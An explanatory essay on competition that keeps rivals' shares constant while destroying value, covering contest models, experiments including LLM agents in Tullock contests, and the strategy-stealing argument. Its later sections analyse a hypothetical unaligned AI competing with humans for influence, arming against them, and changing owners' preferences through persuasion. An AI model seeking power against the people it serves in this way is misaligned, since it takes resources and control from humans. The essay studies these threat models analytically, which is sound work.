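# Competition that leaves rivals' shares unchanged while destroying value

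## Keeping a share and losing value

Competition can use up resources without changing how the competitors divide what remains. Suppose two groups, which could be countries, companies or political movements, each start the year with 50 units of money, labour, land, computing power or other resources that can serve many purposes. Each spends 5 units trying to get ahead of the other or to keep the other from getting ahead. The efforts cancel, so each group still holds half of the total at the end of the year, but the total is now 90 units and each has 45 to use. Relations then worsen, and in a later year each group starts with 50 units again but spends 20. The efforts cancel again and each group still holds half, but the total is now 60 units and each has only 30 to use.

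Both groups have a third less to use in the later year, but an observer who tracked only which group was ahead would see no difference between the two years. A group's *share* is the fraction of all remaining resources it holds or, when the long run is at stake, the fraction of influence over the future. Its *realized value* is what it gets, by its own standards, from the resources it has left after competing. In the example, each group's share stays at 50 percent, while its realized value drops from 45 to 30 if every unit is worth the same to its owner. The drop can be smaller, since a group that wants only to feed its people may get nearly all it wants from 30 units, while one that wants to build as much as possible loses a third of its value. *Burning* is spending resources to change or defend how the total is divided, which makes the total smaller. Economists call this dissipation.

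Neither group can escape by stopping alone. If one cuts its spending to 5 while the other stays at 20, then 75 units remain, and the group that cut back might hold only a third of them. That gives it 25, which is worse than 30. If spending more than 20 would not pay either, the situation is an *equilibrium*, meaning that no side gains by changing its own behaviour alone. (How high the spending goes in equilibrium is a question for contest models, which relate each side's spending to the share it wins.)

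An equilibrium can be *inefficient*, meaning that some change would benefit one side without harming another. Thirty units each is inefficient because both groups would prefer 45, and 45 is inefficient because both would prefer to keep their whole 50. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in his July 2025 talk *Can Goodness Compete?*, defines competition as *negative-sum* when it leaves all participants worse off than some available alternative. One of his examples is an arms race in which both parties would rather keep small arsenals and spend the savings elsewhere, yet each builds a large one to counter the other's. Mutual restraint may not be an available alternative for two countries that have no way to check on each other's arsenals.

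### What burning is easily confused with

Losing share to a rival is a different problem from losing value while shares stay the same. If a group outmanoeuvres its rival and the division of 100 units moves from 50–50 to 60–40, the winner gains the 10 units the loser gives up, and no value is destroyed. The remedies differ as well. Carlsmith, who thinks people conflate the two problems too often, points out that everyone involved wants a negative-sum race to end, so the parties have something to agree on. A group that is gaining share has no such reason to stop.

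A transfer moves resources from one party to another without changing the total. In a theft, for example, the victim has one radio fewer and the thief has one more, though the thief may value it less than the owner did. The legal scholar Richard Posner used theft in *The Social Costs of Monopoly and Regulation* (1974) to explain a cost that the usual accounting of monopoly left out. The chance to steal draws time and money into thieving, and then into protection against thieves. Society loses what those resources could have produced in other uses.

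David Anderson's *The Aggregate Cost of Crime in the United States* (2021) gives some idea of the sizes involved. It estimates the yearly cost of crime at $4.71–5.76 trillion with transfers from victims to criminals included, and $2.86–3.92 trillion without them, so the transfers are worth about $1.85 trillion. The remainder covers much more than burning, including fear and agony as well as police, courts and private protection.

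Plain destruction also shrinks the total. Posner imagines a thief who takes three radios, then drops and breaks one on the way out. Nobody spent that radio on anything. War combines destruction with burning on a large scale. It burns shells and soldiers' time, and it destroys the factories that the shells hit. Two countries that arm for decades but never fight may burn a lot of resources without destroying anything.

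Competitive investment can create value even when it leaves shares unchanged. If two bakeries that compete for the same customers both buy better ovens, each may end up with the customers it had before, but the town has better bread. Someone who looked only at shares would miss that gain, and the ovens would seem as futile as matching arsenals.

### Two tests for waste

Real spending often does several of these things at once, so it helps to have a way of judging how much of it is waste. Two questions do most of the work:

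- **The equal-cut test:** would all sides gain if all of them cut the spending equally?
- **The by-product test:** does the spending produce anything useful besides its effect on the division?

Spending is pure waste when it produces nothing and every rival would gain from a joint cut. In the opening example, the spending made nothing, and a joint cut from 20 units to 5 raises each group's payoff from 30 to 45. Locks, patent races and luxury watches are harder to classify.

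A lock is meant to keep property with its owner rather than create more of it, so it at first looks like pure waste. The economist Steven Shavell's *Individual Precautions to Prevent Theft* (1991) examines such precautions using a model of many identical households and many identical thieves. In the model, iron bars on a window can send a thief to a neighbour's house (diversion), reduce what a thief who gets in can carry off (theft reduction), and, if most houses have them, make theft less profitable, so that thieves do less of it (deterrence). Diversion does nothing for households as a group, because it cancels out once every house has bars. Theft reduction helps the victims, but Shavell does not count it as a gain to society, because stolen goods are a transfer.

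Deterring theft benefits society as well as the owner. Suppose a precaution lowers the chance of a $1,000 theft by 10 percentage points. The owner saves $100 on average. The theft itself is only a transfer, but thieves will put up to about $1,000 worth of effort into stealing $1,000. The precaution frees a tenth of that effort for other uses, so society also saves about $100.

The result of the equal-cut test therefore depends on which effect is larger. Every household would gain from an agreement to buy fewer bars if bars mostly send burglars next door, but the agreement would be a mistake if they mostly deter burglary. Shavell shows that households acting alone may buy more or fewer visible precautions than is best for them as a group. They buy too few hidden safes, because a safe that thieves cannot see from the street diverts nobody, and a single safe has almost no effect on the total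 amount of theft.

Since 1999 the Dutch building code has required burglary-proof windows and doors in all new homes. In *Does Regulation of Built-in Security Reduce Crime?*, Vollaard and van Ours (2011) compared homes built before and after the change, using surveys of 9,784 respondents from 2005 to 2008. They estimate that the rule cut the annual burglary rate in new homes from 1.1 to 0.8 percent, a reduction of 26 percent. They found no evidence that burglars moved to older homes or switched to stealing bicycles or stealing from cars, which counts against the idea that better locks only divert crime to other targets.

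In their raw averages, however, the two-year burglary rate including attempts was nearly the same in the newer homes (4.12 percent) as in the older ones (4.32 percent). Before any adjustment for other differences between the homes, it looks as if burglars kept trying and failed more often. That is good for the owners, but by Shavell's accounting it saves society less than a drop in burglars' efforts would.

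The effect was larger for cars. The same two economists, van Ours and Vollaard, studied the electronic engine immobilizer, which became compulsory in new cars sold in the European Union from 1998. They estimated that it halved the probability of car theft in the Netherlands over 1995–2008, after accounting for displacement.

An article from the Independent Institute, an American think tank, objects more generally to calling locks wasteful. It argues that any good system for protecting property will cost something, and that sensible private precautions are cheaper than having police guard every home around the clock. That seems right, so money spent on locks is waste only to the extent that an available alternative would protect property equally well for less.

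In a patent race, two firms try to develop the same drug. The first to finish gets a patent, which is a temporary legal monopoly, and the other gets nothing. If both halved their research, each would still have an even chance of winning and would save money, so the firms might well gain. But patients would wait longer for the drug, or never get it. The equal-cut test therefore gives the wrong answer unless "all sides" includes people outside the race. A patent race also does far better than an arsenal on the by-product test, because it can produce a drug that patients need.

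It is disputed whether the benefits of research outweigh the waste of patent races. Posner recalls Arnold Plant's older criticism that patents draw more resources into invention than into activities that earn only competitive returns. *Antitrust and Positional Arms Races* (2007), a note in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Public Policy*, cites sources for the traditional reply that the benefits of research far exceed the loss from the race. It also mentions a proposal to make independent invention a defence against a patent suit. This would weaken the incentive to race where several firms would probably have found the invention anyway, which is where a race is likely to waste resources through duplicated work and hurry.

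A luxury watch bought for status comes closest to pure waste. A cheap watch keeps time well, and an expensive one impresses people only as long as most of them wear something cheaper. *Antitrust and Positional Arms Races* lists yachts and engagement rings among positional goods, which buyers value by comparison with what others own. Once the ranking exists, extra spending by everyone leaves it unchanged. The note supports this with reasoning but has no measurements. If every buyer spent half as much, the ranking would stay the same and all of them would have money left over.

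Some buyers enjoy the workmanship for itself, and the price of the watch overstates the loss. If a $10,000 watch takes $2,000 of labour and materials to make, the other $8,000 is a transfer from the buyer to the maker. By Posner's reasoning, though, that $8,000 is a prize, and watchmakers may waste much of it on advertising as they compete for it.

### Lower than before, or lower than it could have been

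"Falling value" can mean having less than before or having less than was possible. Both happen in the opening example, where each group's 30 units are fewer than the 45 it had in the earlier year and fewer than the 50 it would have had if neither side had spent anything. But the second kind of loss can easily happen without the first. If each group had started the later year with 100 units and spent 40 on competing, it would have kept 60, which is more than it ever had before but 40 less than it could have had. In a growing economy, this form of loss is more likely, and it is easier to miss because nobody experiences a decline.

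Competition is negative-sum if it leaves less total value than an available alternative would. The claim that it will leave everyone poorer than they are today is much stronger, because that depends on growth as well as on how much value the competition destroys.

### Why people ask this about AI

Advanced AI here means systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power in today's world. This definition follows Carlsmith's report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), which gives scientific research, engineering, persuasion, and business, military and political strategy as examples of such tasks. Rivals already pay people for these skills when they compete.

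An AI system is aligned with a group when it reliably pursues what that group wants, even if the group wants bad things or its system conflicts with another group's. Carlsmith separates labour from the values that direct it with the example of parents who hire a security guard to protect their children. The guard does the work, and the parents' care for the children directs it. An aligned AI would have the guard's role, so two groups that hate each other could each have AI systems that serve them loyally.

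The question arose from the hope that a group whose AI is aligned with it could keep roughly the share of influence it started with. Carlsmith expects human labour to be wildly uncompetitive with AI in the long run, but the group's AI could compete on its behalf and copy whatever a rival's system did to gain ground (the strategy-stealing assumption, a term he credits to Paul Christiano). He is optimistic that rivals will coordinate to escape many negative-sum races, but he counts such races among the problems that remain after technical alignment succeeds. The hope is only that groups keep their shares, and two groups with equally capable and perfectly loyal AI systems could each keep 50 percent whether each system spent 5, 20 or 45 of its group's 50 units on the contest.

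## How much rivals spend: the contest model

Economists use contest models to work out how much rivals will spend on competing. In a *contest*, each side's share depends on how its spending compares with its rivals', and no side gets its spending back. The economist Gordon Tullock published the standard model in 1980 in work on rent-seeking, which means spending to win a privilege, such as a monopoly licence, rather than to produce something.

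### A prize of fixed size

Suppose n equal rivals compete for a prize worth V. Each spends an amount x, and its share of the prize is x^r divided by the sum of x^r over all n rivals. The exponent r is the *decisiveness* of the contest, or how strongly a lead in spending increases a rival's share. At r = 1 shares are proportional to spending, so a side that spends twice as much as its only rival gets two thirds of the prize. It gets four fifths at r = 2 and about 59 percent at r = 0.5.

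The share can also be a side's chance of winning the whole prize, as in a war or a lawsuit. Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2007), in *Economics of Conflict*, explain that the two interpretations are equivalent for risk-neutral sides.

A side will add to its spending as long as one more unit brings in more than one unit of prize. If its current share is s, one more unit raises that share by r·s·(1 − s)/x. Multiplying by V gives the value of the extra share, and the side stops when that value has fallen to 1:

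r·s·(1 − s)·V / x = 1, so x = r·s·(1 − s)·V

Equal rivals end up with equal shares, so s = 1/n. Each then spends r(n − 1)V/n², and together they spend rV(n − 1)/n.

With a prize of 100 and r = 1, two rivals spend 25 each. Each receives 50 and nets 25, but would have netted 50 if neither had spent anything. Ten rivals spend 9 each, receive 10 each and net 1 each. Adding rivals lowers what each one spends but raises the total, from half the prize with two rivals to nine tenths with ten.

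The formula holds only when r is no greater than n/(n − 1). Above that limit, each rival would spend more than its share of the prize is worth, so it would do better to spend nothing. The limit is 2 for two rivals and about 1.11 for ten. At the limit, the rivals together spend as much as the prize is worth.

With two rivals and r above 2, there is no equilibrium in which each side spends a predictable amount. If both spend heavily, one would rather quit. The other can then cut its spending to almost nothing, which makes it worthwhile for the first to return. Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1993), in *The Solution to the Tullock Rent-Seeking Game When R > 2*, solved this case by letting the sides choose their spending at random. As the economist Ewerhart recounts, they proved that in one such equilibrium the rivals together spend, on average, as much as the prize is worth.

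Spending varies widely around the average. In the extreme case, the highest spender takes everything, however small its lead. *The incidence of overdissipation in rent seeking contests* shows that rivals then together spend more than the prize is worth 50 percent of the time if there are two of them and 44 percent if there are very many. Ewerhart notes that economists have had no good economic reason to limit r to the range where the simple formula works. Real contests may well lie outside that range.

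### Production against arms

Tullock's model omits the source of the money rivals spend, and the prize stays the same size however much they spend. In the model that Jack Hirshleifer and Stergios Skaperdas developed, each side divides its own resources R between production and arms. All the output goes into one pool, which the sides divide by the same share formula. Garfinkel and Skaperdas trace the idea back to the economist Trygve Haavelmo, who in 1954 modelled the choice between producing and grabbing.

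Moving one unit from production to arms raises a side's share, and the side now applies that larger share to the whole pool. The pool also shrinks by one unit, of which the side would have received only the fraction s. If T is the size of the pool, the side stops arming when

r·s·(1 − s)·T / x = s, so x = r·(1 − s)·T

With n equal rivals, s is 1/n and T is n(R − x), which gives x = r(n − 1)(R − x). Each side therefore spends a fraction r(n − 1) / (1 + r(n − 1)) of its resources on arms. If r = 1, two groups with 50 units each would spend 25 on arms and have 25 left to use. The formula holds for any r, because a side that does not arm gets nothing, so no side wants to drop out.

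The table gives the fraction of the prize wasted in Tullock's model and the fraction of all resources wasted in the production model.

| Equal rivals | Fixed prize, r = 0.5 | Fixed prize, r = 1 | Production and arms, r = 0.5 | Production and arms, r = 1 | Production and arms, r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 50% | 33% | 50% | 67% |
| 3 | 33% | 67% | 50% | 67% | 80% |
| 10 | 45% | 90% | 82% | 90% | 95% |

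At low r, the second model gives the larger loss. This is because a side that gives up a unit of production for arms loses only its own share of that unit, while its rivals lose the rest.

Rivals can rarely take everything from one another. Let c be the *contestable fraction*, the part of each side's output that rivals can take by outspending it, while the rest is secure. With two equal sides and r = 1, a unit moved from production to arms now costs its owner 1 − c/2, because the owner would have kept all of the secure part and half of the contestable part. In return, the owner's share of the contestable pool, 2c(R − x), rises by 1/(4x). Setting the gain equal to the cost gives

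c(R − x) / (2x) = 1 − c/2, so x = (c/2)·R

Each side spends c/2 of what it has, where c is the share of output that rivals can take from each other. This fits the opening example, where groups with 50 units each spent 5 in the first year and 20 in the second. They would spend 5 if c were one fifth and 20 if c were four fifths.

It is an equilibrium for both groups to spend 20. If one group spends 20, the other ends up with 30 by also spending 20, about 29.3 by spending 15, about 29.4 by spending 25, and 21 by spending 5.

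### What the parameters stand for

Decisiveness can be read as the absence of luck. Garfinkel and Skaperdas report a proof by the economist Hao Jia that Tullock's formula follows if each side's strength is its spending multiplied by a random factor. A higher r means less randomness. Bad weather, unreliable weapons and unpredictable judges all lower r. A tournament with exact scoring has a high r, and so does a patent race in which finishing a day early wins the whole market.

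Skaperdas and Vaidya (2025), in *Guns, Lawyers, and Markets*, apply the formula to lawsuits and lobbying, where spending buys evidence and argument instead of weapons, and r measures how much better a side's evidence gets when it spends more. They also allow for a built-in advantage, such as favourable geography in a war or having the truth on one's side in court. Suppose the advantage would give one side 90 percent of the prize if both spent the same amount. Each side then spends 0.09·r·V, compared with 0.25·r·V each if they were evenly matched. Both sides spend much less when one is very likely to win, because extra spending by either changes little.

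The contestable fraction depends on law, borders, locks and physics. An army can seize an oil field more easily than the skills of the people who run it. Skaperdas and Vaidya cite an estimate that the world spent about 2.3 percent of its output on its armed forces in 2023. In the two-sided model with r = 1, rivals would spend that much if they could take about 4.6 percent of each other's output. This is a rough translation, since many countries have more than one rival and some show restraint, but it suggests that today's peacetime spending is far below what the model predicts when all output is open to capture.

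For small c and r below about 2, the burned fraction is close to c·r/2, so doubling either parameter roughly doubles the loss. A technology that made property easier to seize, or made spending more decisive, would raise the loss even if the rivals remained perfectly matched.

### Shares that move

In these models, equal rivals keep equal shares, but unequal rivals' shares generally change. Suppose that two equally productive sides have 70 and 30 units and that all output is contestable. Garfinkel and Skaperdas show that each side spends r/(1 + r) of the *average* holding on arms, whatever its own holding is. At r = 1, each spends 25, leaving 50 units, which they split equally. The poorer side's share rises from 30 to 50 percent, but the amount it has to use falls from 30 units to 25.

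When conflict is less decisive, the poorer side gains in both respects. At r = 0.5 each side spends about 17, the pool is about 67, and each side gets about 33, which is more than the 30 that the poorer side started with. The poorer side would therefore agree to stop only if offered more than 30, even though the two sides together lose a third of their combined holdings.

Hirshleifer (1991) named this tendency in *The Paradox of Power*. He explains that the poorer side has good reason to fight harder, so it puts a larger share of its resources into the struggle. But if conflict is decisive enough, he adds, the richer side gains ground. Holdings of 90 and 10 show both outcomes. The poorer side now puts all 10 units into arms. At r = 1 the richer side responds by spending about 22, and the poorer side ends up with 32 percent of the pool. At r = 4 the richer side spends 19, and the poorer side's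 share falls to about 7 percent. The richer side loses value in both cases, falling from 90 units to about 47 at r = 1 and 66 at r = 4.

Secure property makes shares much more stable. If the sides hold 70 and 30 units, r is 1 and only a fifth of output is contestable (c = 0.2), each side spends 5. They end up with 61 and 29 units, so the poorer side's share rises from 30 to 32 percent. When c is small, shares change little and rivals also spend little on the contest.

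Differences in productivity also change shares. In the model, a side that is four times as productive as its rival gets only a third of the pool when r = 1. It gives up more output for each unit of arms, so it arms less. Garfinkel and Skaperdas link this to the long stretch of history in which kings and warriors lived better than the people who produced the goods.

Some of these results depend on specific assumptions. Initial holdings have no effect on power in this model only because the sides are risk-neutral and each side's output can replace the other's. If either assumption fails, the side with larger holdings wins a larger share. Cruz and Torrens (2019), in *The paradox of power revisited*, model groups that fight one another while their members also fight over the group's resources, and find that the paradox holds inside groups but not between them. Chowdhury and Sheremeta (2011) show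 that contests similar to Tullock's can have several equilibria, some with unequal shares even when the prize and the costs are the same for everyone.

### Contests in the laboratory

A typical experiment gives each participant money, part of which they can spend on lottery tickets. The experimenter draws one ticket, its owner wins the prize, and nobody is refunded for their tickets. Each participant's chance of winning equals their share of the tickets, so this is Tullock's contest with r = 1. Two participants competing for $8 should spend $2 each.

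Researchers also decide whether the same people meet again. Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith (1998) tested the paradox of power in some sessions with new partners every round and in others with fixed partners. Fixed partners have a chance to settle on low spending.

People spend more in these contests than the equilibrium predicts, and the equilibrium is already wasteful. Dickson and colleagues describe this overspending as a routine finding, and *Evolutionary equilibrium in contests* notes that it is also well documented in all-pay auctions, where the highest spender wins and everyone pays. The equilibrium figures above may therefore understate how much people waste.

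There are several explanations for overspending. Participants who enjoy winning act as if the prize were larger. Participants may also overrate their own efforts. In the model in *Overconfidence in Tullock Contests* (Sekeris and a co-author, 2025), overconfidence always draws more players into the contest and can push total spending above the value of the prize, but once it is high relative to the number of players, further increases lower spending. The economist Roman Sheremeta tested the rival explanations together in an eight-part experiment in 2016 and, according to *Evolutionary equilibrium in contests*, found significant support for the existing theories, so a single cause is unlikely to account for all of the overspending.

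People may also care about doing better than their rivals. Suppose each side tries to maximize the gap between its own payoff and the average payoff of the others. The prize is then effectively worth n/(n − 1) times V, because winning it both helps the winner and hurts the others. Each side spends rV/n, for a total of rV. With r = 1, two such rivals spend the whole prize, while two who cared only about their own payoffs would spend half. Leininger's *Is it really Overdissipation?* studies the evolutionary version of this argument, in which strategies survive by outperforming others. In an ordinary equilibrium, rivals' total spending never exceeds the prize on average, and at r = 1 any finite number of rivals spend less than the prize. Under evolutionary pressure, they can spend all of it even at r = 1.

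Dickson and colleagues give a reason to doubt that the overspending carries over to high stakes. People usually value each extra unit less as they get more, so a group that can get most of what it wants from a modest part of a huge prize has less reason to fight for the rest. In their model, contestants fight hard over small prizes and hold back over large ones. That would reconcile the laboratory results, where prizes are small, with the old puzzle in the study of rent-seeking of why those who compete for very valuable privileges often spend little on the effort.

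There is little evidence so far on how AI agents behave in contests. Teo (2026, *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*) looked for published comparisons of people and language models in Tullock contests or all-pay auctions and found none. Teo suggests that language models reach the textbook solution of well-known games because it is in their training data, while people deviate from it because they cannot do the full calculation. If that is right, AI agents might avoid the overspending found among people but would still waste the equilibrium amount.

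Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, come closest to a direct test. Their agents, which ran on Google's Gemini Pro, bid for shares of a resource under rules that match Tullock's contest with r = 1. When the agents were instructed to maximize their own profit in the current round only, repeated play led to the equilibrium. In that equilibrium, two agents who each value the resource at 2 each bid 0.5 and earn a profit of 0.5.

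Other agents played ten rounds with different instructions. They were told that if everyone cuts bids by the same factor, costs fall and the division stays the same, and they were advised to bid low as a signal, match low bids and punish high ones. In one round, the agents bid 0.1 and 0.2. The lower bidder received a third of the resource but made a profit of about 0.57, more than at the equilibrium. The agents later reached outcomes close to the best available for both.

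This shows that the agents could follow a plan for restraint, but it is little evidence of whether they would find one themselves, since the researchers gave them both the insight and the strategy. Restraint also depended on what the agents could observe. In games with more agents, they did not come near the best joint outcome when they could see only the total of all bids, not each rival's bid. In a related game about how much firms produce, an agent dropped its restraint in the final round, when there was no future cooperation to protect.

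In *Not Yet*, Dagaev, Ivanov and colleagues (2026) found that people outperformed language models in a tournament of Colonel Blotto, a game in which players divide a force among several battlefields. Every player has to use the same total force, so the result is evidence about skill at competing but not about how much competitors choose to spend.

### Objections to the model

One objection is that the share formula is arbitrary, and some important results do depend on it. In Tullock's formula, only the *ratio* of spending matters. If neither side spends anything, either can take the whole prize by spending a penny, so peace without arms can never be an equilibrium. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, compared this with a formula in which the *difference* matters. If the two sides spend x and y, the first side's share is 1/(1 + e^(k(y − x))), where k measures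 how strongly a lead in spending affects the shares.

A unit of spending can then raise a side's share by at most k/4. If V is less than 4/k, no spending pays for itself, and both sides spend nothing even without an agreement. For larger prizes, there is no equilibrium in which the sides spend predictable amounts, so economists have used this version less. The result that two sides together spend half the prize at r = 1 therefore comes from one particular formula. Under that formula, a tiny lead over a rival who spends nothing wins the whole prize, while under this one it gains almost nothing. It is not obvious which better describes cyberattacks or political advertising.

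The formula can be derived from a few plausible axioms, or from the assumption that luck multiplies each side's effort. (The difference version arises if luck adds to effort instead.) But as of 2007, Garfinkel and Skaperdas knew of no attempt to estimate such formulas from data on actual conflicts. Without estimates, it is hard to say which value of r applies to a particular conflict. In other formulas, the effect of a parameter can change direction. In *Suppression and Empowerment in Contests* (2026), total spending rises as players become somewhat better at suppressing one another, then falls once suppression is strong enough that they start to randomize.

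Another objection is that the models describe a single encounter, while real rivals meet again and can punish each other. Suppose that two rivals compete for the same prize every year with r = 1 and have a truce under which neither spends anything. Each side then gains V/2 a year. A side that breaks the truce by spending a tiny amount takes the whole prize once, but both then return to the equilibrium, where each gains only V/4 a year after its spending. The truce therefore holds if each side values next year's payoff at two thirds or more of this year's. With n rivals, the threshold is n/(n + 1), so ten rivals need to value next year at about 91 percent of this year. Rivals must also be able to see each other's spending. Where these conditions hold, the equilibrium of a single contest overstates the loss, possibly by a great deal.

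But repetition does not always help. *When Growth leads to Zero-sum Conflict* (Delgado-Vega and Lee, 2024) studies two sides that each choose, in each period, between enlarging a shared pie and grabbing a larger slice of it. If both grab, their attempts cancel and the pie stops growing. Suppose that a contribution adds one unit to the pie and a successful grab moves 1/64 of the pie. Two equal sides stop contributing once the pie passes 31 units, because a grab then brings more than the half unit that a side gets back from its own contribution.

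Patience does not change the result. The gain from grabbing increases with the size of the pie while the gain from further growth does not, so cooperation must end at some point. Because both sides can foresee this, the threat of ending it early deters neither of them. If the sides start with unequal shares, the one with the smaller share stops contributing first. Shares then move towards equality until both sides are fighting, and after that they never change. The loss in this model is forgone growth, which a count of arms spending would miss because neither side has to buy weapons.

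## Whether strategy-stealing arguments concede the loss

The claim that people with aligned AI can keep their share of influence, as equal rivals do in the contest models, rests on the strategy-stealing argument. Later writers debate the version in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. In his example, humans control 99 percent of the world's resources and an unaligned AI controls 1 percent. The hope is that at least 99 percent of the universe's resources will end up serving human purposes.

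That hope is about the resources people get to use, while the argument gives them a share of influence. If the competitors destroy resources as they compete, people can keep their share and still have less to use.

The name comes from the theory of board games, where a strategy-stealing argument proves that the second player in certain games has no guaranteed way of winning. If the second player had one, the first player could make any opening move, then follow the same method and also win, which is impossible. The proof requires a game in which both sides have the same moves and an extra move never hurts. The AI version has little in common with this proof beyond the idea of copying, since the competitors act at the same time and divide a prize.

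### Taylor's theorem

At the start of *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Christiano credits the argument to Jessica Taylor, another alignment researcher. In Taylor's setting, n players each choose an action from the same list and receive a share, which may depend on everyone's actions and on some unknown fact about the world. Shares are never negative and always add up to one, which makes this a *unit-sum game*. The game is also symmetric, meaning that if two players swap actions, they swap shares, so nobody has a built-in advantage.

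Her Theorem 2 concerns a coalition with at least (k − 1)/k of the players, where k is a whole number above 1. If the coalition knows how the other players choose their actions, it has a policy that gives it an expected share of at least (k − 1)/k, whatever the unknown fact turns out to be.

With 99 human players and one AI player, k is 100. The AI chooses its action at random with certain probabilities (a fixed choice is the special case where one action has probability 1), and each human independently chooses with the same probabilities. All 100 players are then in the same position, so they expect equal shares. The shares add up to one, so each player expects 1/100 and the humans together expect 99/100. The humans copy a larger minority in groups. If ten AI players act together against 90 humans, the humans form nine groups of ten, each copying the ten AIs, and each of the ten groups expects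 a tenth.

The guarantee rounds down when the coalition's size is not a whole multiple of the opposition's. A coalition of 60 percent can be sure of only half, because it contains only one group as large as the 40 percent opposing it. A commenter on Taylor's proof noted that this cannot be improved in general, because in some games coalitions just short of two thirds can get no more than half. Taylor shows that minority coalitions have no guarantee, using a game in which everyone names a number and the players who named the majority's number split the whole prize. A majority that secretly agrees on a random number takes nearly everything.

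Taylor herself points out that the best way to gather resources depends on where an agent is and what it already has. Humans would therefore have to copy the AI's *method* of turning its situation into a plan, and she does not find it obvious how anyone could do that.

Suppose the players can destroy value. The proof uses the unit-sum condition only in its last step, to turn equal shares into shares of 1/100. Without that condition, let each player's payoff be its share multiplied by a total that depends on what all the players do, but not on which player does what. The symmetry still gives every player the same expected payoff, so the humans together still get 99 times as much as the AI. That could be 99 units or less than one unit, depending on how much value the players destroyed. Taylor's theorem is consistent with any amount of destruction because the definition of a unit-sum game leaves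 destruction out.

Taylor notes that the proof does not require the humans to coordinate better than the minority does, because each group only has to match a minority of its own size. This strength becomes a weakness once the total can shrink, because coordination matters a great deal for what the humans' share is worth, even though they may not need it to keep that share.

### Ninety-nine to one

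The production model with r = 1 and all output contestable shows how much value can be lost. Suppose the humans hold 99 units and the unaligned AI holds one. If the humans compete as 99 separate groups, each as hostile to the other groups as to the AI, there are 100 equal rivals with one unit each. Each uses up 99 percent of its resources competing. Only one of the original 100 units is left, and the humans get 99 percent of it.

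If the humans act as one, the AI puts its whole unit into arms because it can capture far more output than it gives up. If the humans put x units into arms, they get x/(x + 1) of the 99 − x units of output that remain. Their payoff is highest at x = 9, where they get 90 percent of 90 units, or 81.

| How the humans compete | Resources left, of 100 | Humans' share | Humans' realized value | AI's realized value |
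|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99 separate groups | 1 | 99% | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Two equal blocs | 49 | 98% | 48 | 1 |
| One united group | 90 | 90% | 81 | 9 |

Uniting gives the humans their smallest share of the total but about 80 times as much realized value as staying divided. The AI also gains from human unity, since it gets a tenth of 90 units instead of a hundredth of one. Most of the damage comes from humans competing with each other, and even a single split causes a lot of it. Two equal human blocs each spend about 25 units, mainly because of one another, and the humans as a whole keep 33 units fewer than if they were united.

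The united humans could keep their 99 percent share by copying the AI exactly. But the AI puts everything it has into arms, so the humans would have to do the same, and nothing of value would be left.

The numbers depend on the strong assumptions that rivals can take everything from each other, that they meet once and cannot make agreements, that the AI is exactly as good as the humans at producing and fighting, and that every unit is worth the same to its owner. The first assumption matters most. If only a fraction c of output is contestable, each of n equal rivals wastes c(n − 1)/n of its resources, so when c is 5 percent the 100 rivals waste just under 5 percent. The humans then get about 94 units if divided and about 96 if united, a difference that hardly justifies a world government. The gap widens when fighting is more decisive. At r = 2 with everything contestable, divided humans keep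 about half a unit and united humans about 90.

Christiano replies to worries about a small hostile minority by saying that a majority can simply stop it. In the example, if the humans could keep the AI from arming, they would hold on to all 99 of their units instead of 81, so they should be willing to give up as many as 18 units to stop it. The contest formula rules this out by assumption, because it gives a share of the pool to any side that puts any resources into the contest. A real police force or army with 99 times the resources might do much better than the formula allows.

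The reply doesn't help divided humans, though. If the AI vanished, 99 separate groups would still destroy 98/99 of what they had, leaving one unit among them. The majority can stop the minority only if it acts together, and a majority that can do that has already avoided most of the loss.

### Why Christiano expects little loss

Christiano gives three reasons for thinking that the assumption might hold, and they have different consequences for burning.

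The first claim is that copying works for most ways of gaining power. If an unaligned AI makes money by trading or building factories, an aligned AI can do the same and pay the proceeds to its owners. The owners need to gain *flexible* influence, meaning influence they can decide how to use later, since people do not yet know what they want in the long run. The claim is only about shares, so it holds when two sides copy each other's arms purchases, even if the spending leaves both worse off.

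Christiano's second reason does bear on the total. He expects groups with different preferences to approach efficient outcomes eventually, because whenever an outcome is inefficient, there is some change that everyone would prefer. In the 99-to-1 example, all 100 rivals would prefer a truce, which would leave each of them with a whole unit instead of a hundredth of one. Someone who accepts Christiano's premise would therefore expect them to reach a truce. Christiano isn't certain of this, and he gives bargaining failures as a reason for doubt. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on conflict between powerful AIs, suggests that AIs able to make credible commitments could use them to cooperate, but could also lock themselves into incompatible demands.

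The word "eventually" allows for a long and wasteful period before any agreement, and a later treaty doesn't restore what the rivals used up. Christiano addresses this loss with his third reason, which is that present choices barely change what is achievable in the long run, because the total depends mostly on distant stars that nobody can influence yet. Settling space sooner would give access to more resources, but decisions made now shift the date by decades, while the relevant changes in the universe take billions of years. An arms race that delayed everything by fifty years would therefore reduce the total by something like one part in a hundred million.

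The second reason is that bargaining should prevent burning in the far future, and the third is that burning in the near future is too small to matter. Both can fail. The third fails for people who care mainly about their own lifetimes and their children's, because fifty years of wasted output is most of what they have at stake. It also fails if the competition causes human extinction, an exception Christiano makes himself, or if the rivals burn the resources of the stars in a race to claim them. In that last case, the argument depends entirely on bargaining to prevent the loss.

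### Failures that cost value rather than share

Christiano presents the assumption as a plausible default and lists eleven ways it could fail. In several, shares of influence change because some values gain influence more easily than others. For example, it may be easier to build AIs and institutions that pursue goals whose achievement is easy to check, and easier for groups to coordinate around simple goals. In others, humans could defend their share, but only by accepting some other loss.

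One of these is *persuasion as fragility*. If an aligned AI does whatever its owner wants, an opponent can change what the owner wants instead of defeating the AI. People could defend themselves by talking to others only under tightly controlled conditions. If this worked, they would keep their share, but most would lose much of what they want to do, such as talking to friends and strangers, reading, and arguing about politics. The same problem applies to physical survival. An AI that wants only flexible influence can run on any computer, while the humans behind a rival AI need air, food and protection from engineered diseases. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who is fairly sympathetic to strategy-stealing, accepts that it may require very unpleasant forms of self-defence, such as living in a bunker sealed against pathogens and limiting contact with outside ideas.

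This differs slightly from the arms race in the opening example because the owner's resources may remain intact while the owner cannot enjoy them. It still fits the definition of falling realized value.

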